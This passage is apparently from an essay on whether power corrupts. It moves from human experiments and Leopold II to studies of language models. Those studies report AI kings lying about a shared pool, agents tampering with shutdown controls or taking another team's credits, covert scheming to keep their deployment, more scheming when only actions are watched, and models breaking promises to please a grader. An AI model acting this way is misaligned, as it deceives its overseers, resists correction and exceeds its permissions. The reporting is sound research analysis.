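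Other ways of making people feel powerful haven't produced much more reliable results. In a well-known experiment, people who recalled a time when they had power became worse at taking another person's perspective. The finding didn't replicate when about 20 universities repeated the experiment in a joint project published in 2016. In 2015 Eva Ranehill and colleagues had 200 people stand or sit in expansive or cramped poses. Those in the expansive poses said they felt more powerful but took no more financial risks.

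Guinote writes in her review that the various ways of manipulating power generally have similar effects. This agreement doesn't show that each method is reliable, because journals have tended to publish experiments that worked, so weak methods can seem to agree with strong ones.

Guinote and colleagues' own experiments were small, and several of the key results only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. I think power probably brings out differences between people, because the idea is plausible and several kinds of experiment support it. I am much less sure that a passing cue can reverse the effect.

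The experiments with real stakes are more convincing, but their leaders were students who held power for an hour or so over strangers they would never knowingly meet. An hour is long enough to notice a new opportunity, but it may be far too short to come to enjoy being obeyed or to despise one's subordinates. These experiments could therefore easily miss the slow corruption that Acton's readers usually have in mind.

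### Leopold in Belgium and in the Congo

Historical cases cover decades, instead of the hour an experiment might last, but nobody assigns people to rule at random. Leading Blog's *Corruptible* (2022), a summary of a book by the political scientist Brian Klaas, lists reasons why power can seem to have made people worse when it hasn't. Rulers sometimes have only bad choices. They also get better at wrongdoing with practice, have more chances to do harm, and are watched more closely. Klaas still thinks power usually makes people worse.

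Leopold II ruled Belgium and the Congo Free State at the same time and had more power in the Congo, so comparing his conduct in the two avoids the usual problem of comparing a young man with an old one. As king of the Belgians, he needed a minister's signature for his official acts, but no parliament could stop him in the Congo Free State, which he owned.

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith use Leopold to illustrate their theory of political survival. They assume that all rulers want to stay in power and control as much money as they can, but need different numbers of supporters. Suppose a ruler has 100 units to spend. He can divide them among his essential supporters as bribes, or build roads and schools worth 2 units to every person in the country. If he needs 10 supporters, a bribe gives each 10 units, so he bribes them. If he needs 1,000, a bribe gives each only 0.1, so he does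 better to build the roads and schools. Everyone else in the country then benefits too, whether or not he cares about those people.

Leopold needed broad support to rule Belgium but only his hired gunmen to rule the Congo, so the theory predicts that he would govern the two very differently even with the same goals.

The case is strong evidence against one form of corruption, in which absolute power made Leopold cruel in general. If it had, one would expect some of that cruelty to appear in how he governed Belgium. One could reply that he had become cruel but couldn't act on it there. But he also seems to have had the relevant aim before he had the power. In the early 1860s, before he was king, he studied how the Dutch made Java profitable with forced labor and liked what he read, and he wanted a colony for years before he got one.

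That history makes it hard to tell whether power revealed a hidden goal or changed how Leopold acted on the same goals. He presented his Congo venture as a humanitarian project, so he was certainly hiding something. If he was hiding a willingness to inflict almost any suffering for profit, then power exposed a harmful aim. But many people want profit, and he may have differed from them mainly in being able to pursue it without anyone stopping him. There is little sign that he wanted Congolese people to suffer for its own sake.

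The timing suggests that profit mattered a great deal. Leopold claimed absolute authority over the Congo from 1885, but the rubber terror took place mostly in the 1890s and later, when bicycle and car tires had made wild rubber very valuable. His legal power was the same before the boom, although his actual control of the territory was still growing, which also helps explain the delay.

Belgium and the Congo differed in much more than the number of supporters Leopold needed. He lived among Belgians and never visited the Congo. He shared a religion with most of his Belgian subjects and a language with many of them, and like most European rulers of his time he regarded Africans as inferior. Belgian newspapers could report on a strike in Liège within a day, while news from the rubber districts took months and usually passed through his own officials. Belgium also had no wild rubber. Any of these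 differences could have made his rule harsher in the Congo even if he had needed as many supporters there as in Belgium.

The neighboring French Congo helps to separate some of these differences. France was a republic whose leaders answered to millions of voters. Yet from 1899 it handed much of that colony to private companies, which also took hostages and forced people to gather rubber. The people gathering the rubber could not vote the French government out.

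## Experiments in which the same AI model holds more power

Unlike a person, a language model can be copied. Training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to text. Those weights stay the same however often the model runs, unless someone trains it further. Researchers can therefore put copies of one model in every position in a group and give one copy more power than the rest.

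Giving one copy of a model power over other copies removes two problems with studies of people. The copy that rules can't have started out worse than the copies it rules, so selection can't explain why it behaves worse. Holding power also can't change the model permanently, because its weights are the same after the experiment as before.

The same model may still have different goals in different roles, however, because its goals can depend on its prompt. A model prompted to act as a king may pursue something it wouldn't pursue as a peasant. If "act one way as a king and another way as a peasant" counts as a single fixed goal, the fixed-goal explanation can't be tested, as with Yudkowsky's revolutionary. A more useful question is whether one simple goal, such as earning as much money as possible, can explain what the model does in every position.

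A role alone can change how a model behaves. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had six models converse in roles of unequal rank, such as school principal and teacher. All six were more persuasive in the senior role. GPT-4.1, for instance, succeeded 23.2% of the time as the senior and 19.5% as the junior. Models also complied slightly more often with unsafe requests from a superior. The principal had no real means of rewarding or punishing the teacher, so the models were probably imitating how people of different ranks talk.

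### A shared pool with a boss or a king

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) adapted the human experiment with bosses and kings for language models. Four copies of a model share a pool that starts at $120 and play up to twelve rounds. In each round, each player can take up to $30, in multiples of $3. Whatever they leave then doubles, up to $120, so the pool refills completely if they leave at least $60. If they leave less than $12, the pool collapses for good.

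In one version, four equal citizens choose at the same time. In the others, as in the human experiment, a leader chooses last, after seeing what the other three took. A boss has the same $30 limit as the workers, while a king can take everything the peasants leave. Comparing a boss with equal citizens therefore mixes the effect of rank with the effects of moving last and knowing more. The boss and king versions differ only in the limit and the wording of the prompts, so comparing them shows the effect of the limit more clearly.

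The table shows how often the pool lasted all twelve rounds. Each percentage comes from five runs.

| Model | Equals | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 100% | 0% |
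| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% |

In total, the pool lasted in 52 of 55 runs with equals, 36 with a boss and 15 with a king. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), which puts models in government roles under three systems of authority, suggests that failures of this kind may depend less on the model than on the institutions around it. In the pool games, both mattered a great deal. Raising the leader's limit reduced the share of GPT-5 runs in which the pool lasted from 100% to 0%, but GPT-4o's pool lasted under the same kind of king.

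Five runs is a small sample, and it provides even less evidence here because Borah used the setting that makes a model's answers least random, and several models gave the same result every time. With more random answers, GPT-4o's pool under a king lasted in four runs out of five. The models are also old by now, since GPT-4o came out in 2024 and GPT-5 in 2025.

### What a selfish king should take

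The payoffs in each round are those of the human game: a player earns a third of what he takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. If the peasants leave *R* dollars and the king takes *x* of them, he earns

*x*/3 + (*R* − *x*)/4 = *R*/4 + *x*/12.

Each extra dollar the king takes earns him only about 8 cents in that round. Suppose the peasants leave $90 in the last round. The king earns $30 if he takes it all and $22.50 if he takes none. Taking it all costs each of the three peasants $22.50, but a king who cares only about his own money will do it because he has no later earnings to protect.

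Earlier in the game, the same king should take less. If the peasants leave $90 and he takes $30, he earns $25 and the remaining $60 doubles back to $120. He earns $305 if he does this for eleven rounds and takes everything in the twelfth, but only $30 if he takes everything in the first round, because that ends the game.

GPT-4o's king roughly followed the patient plan, taking about $15 to $20 a round until the last round, when it took about $75. In the first round of one run, the king reasoned that its goal was "to maximize my payoff over the long term", and it took nothing, partly to encourage the peasants to be moderate too. In the final round, a GPT-4o king reasoned that there was "no need to consider sustainability or regeneration." The jump fits a fixed selfish goal, because there were no future rounds left to consider. It doesn't show power corrupting the king, which had exactly as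 much power in round twelve as in round eleven.

The king's earlier restraint is weak evidence of kindness. When the peasants left $84, it could have taken $24 without shrinking the next round's pool. It took $15 instead, giving up only 75 cents.

Citizens with equal power and no king also took as much as they could in the last round, though a king can take more. With three of the models, the four citizens together earned exactly $920 in every run. They would earn this by taking a total of $60 in each of the first eleven rounds, which earns the group $80 a round, and then $30 each in the last round, which earns the group $40.

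Borah considers GPT-4o's kings the most like human ones because they took about $17 in the first round, close to the $18 reported for human kings. But the $18 is only what the human kings took beyond the other players' $30 limit. The human game also had only one round, so GPT-4o's last round is a fairer comparison than its first.

### Kings who made themselves poorer

Most of the other kings earned far less than a selfish king should, so greed alone can't explain their choices. In one run, GPT-4o mini's peasants left $78 and its king took $72, which earned it $25.50. Taking $18 would have earned it $21 and kept the pool full. If the peasants had kept leaving $78, a patient king would have earned $257 over the whole game.

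Neither a patient desire for money nor an impatient one fits what GPT-4o mini did in both positions. If it cared only about money in the current round, it should always take the full $30 as a citizen, because a citizen also gains 8 cents in that round for every extra dollar it takes. Four such citizens would empty the pool immediately, but GPT-4o mini's citizens kept it going for twelve rounds in every run.

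GPT-4o mini also seems to have known the rules of good management. In separate tests, it picked a sustainable amount every time. In another test, all six models nearly always recognized that a sustainable strategy earns more over many rounds than an immediate grab. The kings may not have known about the $12 threshold, since the published prompts don't mention it and some kings calculated as if $3 would grow back to $6. But even a king who believed this should have seen that leaving $6 meant a pool of $12 in the next round instead of $120.

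A more likely explanation is that the model calculated its payoff for one round instead of for the whole game. The leader's prompt gives the exact amount still "available to you", which makes one round's payoff easy to calculate. When GPT-4o mini played the king, it compared its earnings from taking $78, $75 and $72, and barely considered the other eleven rounds. This resembles Guinote's suggestion that power changes which of a person's goals get attention. The networks in the shopkeeper's world also missed their best action.

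### Why GPT-5's pool collapsed under a king

Across the eleven models, pools generally collapsed sooner when the leader took a larger share of what the others had left. GPT-5's results are puzzling because its bosses and kings took nearly the same share on average (37.3% and 37.5%), yet the pool always lasted under a boss and never under a king. Its kings even took less in the first round, about $26 compared with $30 for its bosses.

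The two averages are similar partly by coincidence. GPT-5's boss took $30 of roughly $93 (32%) in most rounds. The group's earnings suggest that it took all the remaining money in the last round, which raised its average. The kings' games ended after fewer than four rounds on average, and their share varied much more from run to run.

The other players' behavior differed more. Each worker took about $9 a round and exceeded its fair share, an eighth of the pool, only in the last round. Three workers and a boss therefore took about $57 in total, which left enough for the pool to refill. GPT-5's peasants exceeded their fair share in 64% of their decisions, partly because they failed to cut back as the pool shrank. But they also had a reason to take more at the start. One reasoned that taking $30 guaranteed it $10 even if the king then emptied the pool.

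GPT-5 took more than its fair share in 70% of rounds as king and in every round as boss. So the king may have been no greedier than a boss, and most of the damage may have come from how the peasants responded to its power. This fits the fixed-goal explanation well, because a GPT-5 worker and a GPT-5 peasant may both want money, but only the peasant faces a leader who can take everything it leaves behind.

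The peasants' fears could also be mistaken. In one run, all of o3's peasants concluded that the king would almost certainly take whatever they left, so they took as much as they could. In another run, o3's peasants left $69 and its king took only $9, because that left exactly the $60 needed to refill the pool. Like Fearon's rising country, the king could not credibly promise such restraint in advance.

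Borah repeated the king game with the neutral names "Agent D" and "Agent A" to check whether the word "king" itself encourages a model to act like a tyrant from a story. The name made little difference to the two models tested. GPT-4o mini still emptied the pool almost immediately, and GPT-4o still kept it going for twelve rounds. Borah didn't run this test on GPT-5, even though the change from boss to king had strongly affected it.

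In another version, the king could announce the size of the pool before the peasants chose, and was told that the announcement didn't have to be true. Kings from the six main models misstated the size in 108 of 115 rounds, usually making the pool sound smaller. This didn't make the pool collapse detectably sooner, but the kings took a larger share of it. The instructions came close to suggesting the lie, so the frequent lying is weak evidence that the models had been hiding a wish to deceive.

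### Shortcuts that help and shortcuts that don't

If a model takes power only as a means to something else, it should stop taking power when that wouldn't help. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested this with ten models and seven computer tasks of the kind an office might give an AI assistant. In one task, the assistant has to keep a company's online services running although the team's budget is nearly gone. It can scale the services down and ask for an extension, or it can take a shortcut and move credits from another team. In other tasks, the shortcut is to tamper with the controls that will soon shut a machine down.

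The most useful comparison is between two versions that both permit the shortcut. The models used it in 17 of 210 runs when it helped with the task and in 1 of 210 when it didn't. A model that sought extra resources or tried to stay switched on for its own sake might have used the shortcut in both versions.

Although the shortcut was useless for the assigned task, the extra computing credits could still have served a private aim, as the theory of instrumental convergence would predict for a model that had one. The models' tendency not to seek the credits is some evidence against such aims, but the tasks were short, so stockpiled credits might never have become useful.

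When the shortcut was forbidden, the models used it in 4 of 210 runs. That rose to 37 when the official way of completing the task no longer worked. In the threshold formula, this change lowered the value of cooperating, because a model that followed the rules would now fail at its task. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference, which isn't very surprising, since in that version they could still nearly always complete the task the official way.

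Overall, the models used a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or about 5%, and two of the ten models accounted for two-thirds of these cases. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that such behavior doesn't show what a model's goals are or that different goals would lead to the same behavior. The models they tested were current in the spring of 2026, and most now have successors.

### Adding a goal to the prompt

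An experimenter can also alter a model's goal without changing its weights. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) placed five models in 400 invented workplaces and varied what the prompt told them, to learn what leads a model to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue a goal that conflicts with its assigned task. The newest model dates from spring 2025.

When the prompt mentioned no long-term goal and applied no pressure, the models schemed in 22% to 32% of runs. Pressure, such as a warning that failure would lead to replacement, added 2 to 8 percentage points. A long-term goal, such as making sure the model's own deployment continued, raised the rates to between 74% and 81% for the four models with published figures, and adding pressure to the goal raised them only a little more.

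Here the model's goal changed while its power stayed the same, which shows how easily a few words in a prompt can give the same model a different goal. A researcher who gives a model more power, for example by changing its role from peasant to king, therefore needs to check that the new prompt hasn't also changed its goal.

When the prompt said that someone was watching the model's actions but not its reasoning, the rate of scheming rose by about five points in three of the five models. Saying that someone was watching both made little difference. If the models simply feared getting caught, they should have behaved better. Perhaps the warning made them think about evasion. The definition of scheming may also have contributed, because it counts only covert conduct. A model that responds to monitoring by hiding more can therefore score higher without doing more harm.

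The overall rates don't estimate how often models scheme in ordinary use, because Ruan and colleagues kept only scenarios in which at least one model had already schemed. They also used another language model to judge the runs. Compared with human judgments, that judge missed no scheming, and its accuracy and precision were both 83%. Those figures can all be true only if the judge wrongly flagged every run in the sample that had no scheming. The differences between conditions are more informative than the rates, since the same judge assessed every condition.

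### When training changes what a model seeks

The models in these experiments kept the same weights throughout. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) instead studied a model whose weights were changing, using four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to make it more capable and included no safety training. In this kind of training, a grader, usually automatic, scores the model's answers, and the training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

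Højmark and colleagues suspected that the model was learning to seek the grader's approval instead of doing what its users and developers wanted. Ordinary tests can't distinguish these aims, because both lead to the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Telling the model that the grader's rewards differ from what the developers want doesn't work well, since the model may suspect it is being tested.

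The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training copies of it on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy was taught that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. Another was taught the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its coding task.

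The early snapshot broke its promise in 40% of runs when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and in 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A developer who tested the late snapshot only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty would have seen it keep its promise in 91% of runs.

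Højmark and colleagues used harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, to check whether training had simply made the model more responsive to everyone's wishes or better at absorbing documents. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. Its choices changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other authorities against each other. The researchers also tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please one authority, and in most cases it correctly identified that authority.

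The early and late snapshots faced the same task with the same tools and had read the same documents, so they behaved differently because the model had changed, not because it had new options. Of all these AI experiments, this one comes closest to showing corruption, but the model had gained no power over anyone. It changed because its training rewarded whatever pleased the grader.

It is also uncertain whether the model's final goals changed. A model may want the grader's approval for its own sake, or it may have learned that approval serves some other goal, such as keeping developers from modifying it. The measurement doesn't distinguish these cases. In the second case, the model's final goal could have been the same all along, and the model would have little reason to keep pleasing graders once it was too powerful for anyone to modify.

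Højmark and colleagues point out that researchers could also use the method to study other tendencies. Researchers might, for example, train one copy of a model to believe that its operators can shut it down and another to believe that they can't, then give both copies the same tasks. The copies would actually have equal power, so any difference in their behavior would have to come from their beliefs about their power.
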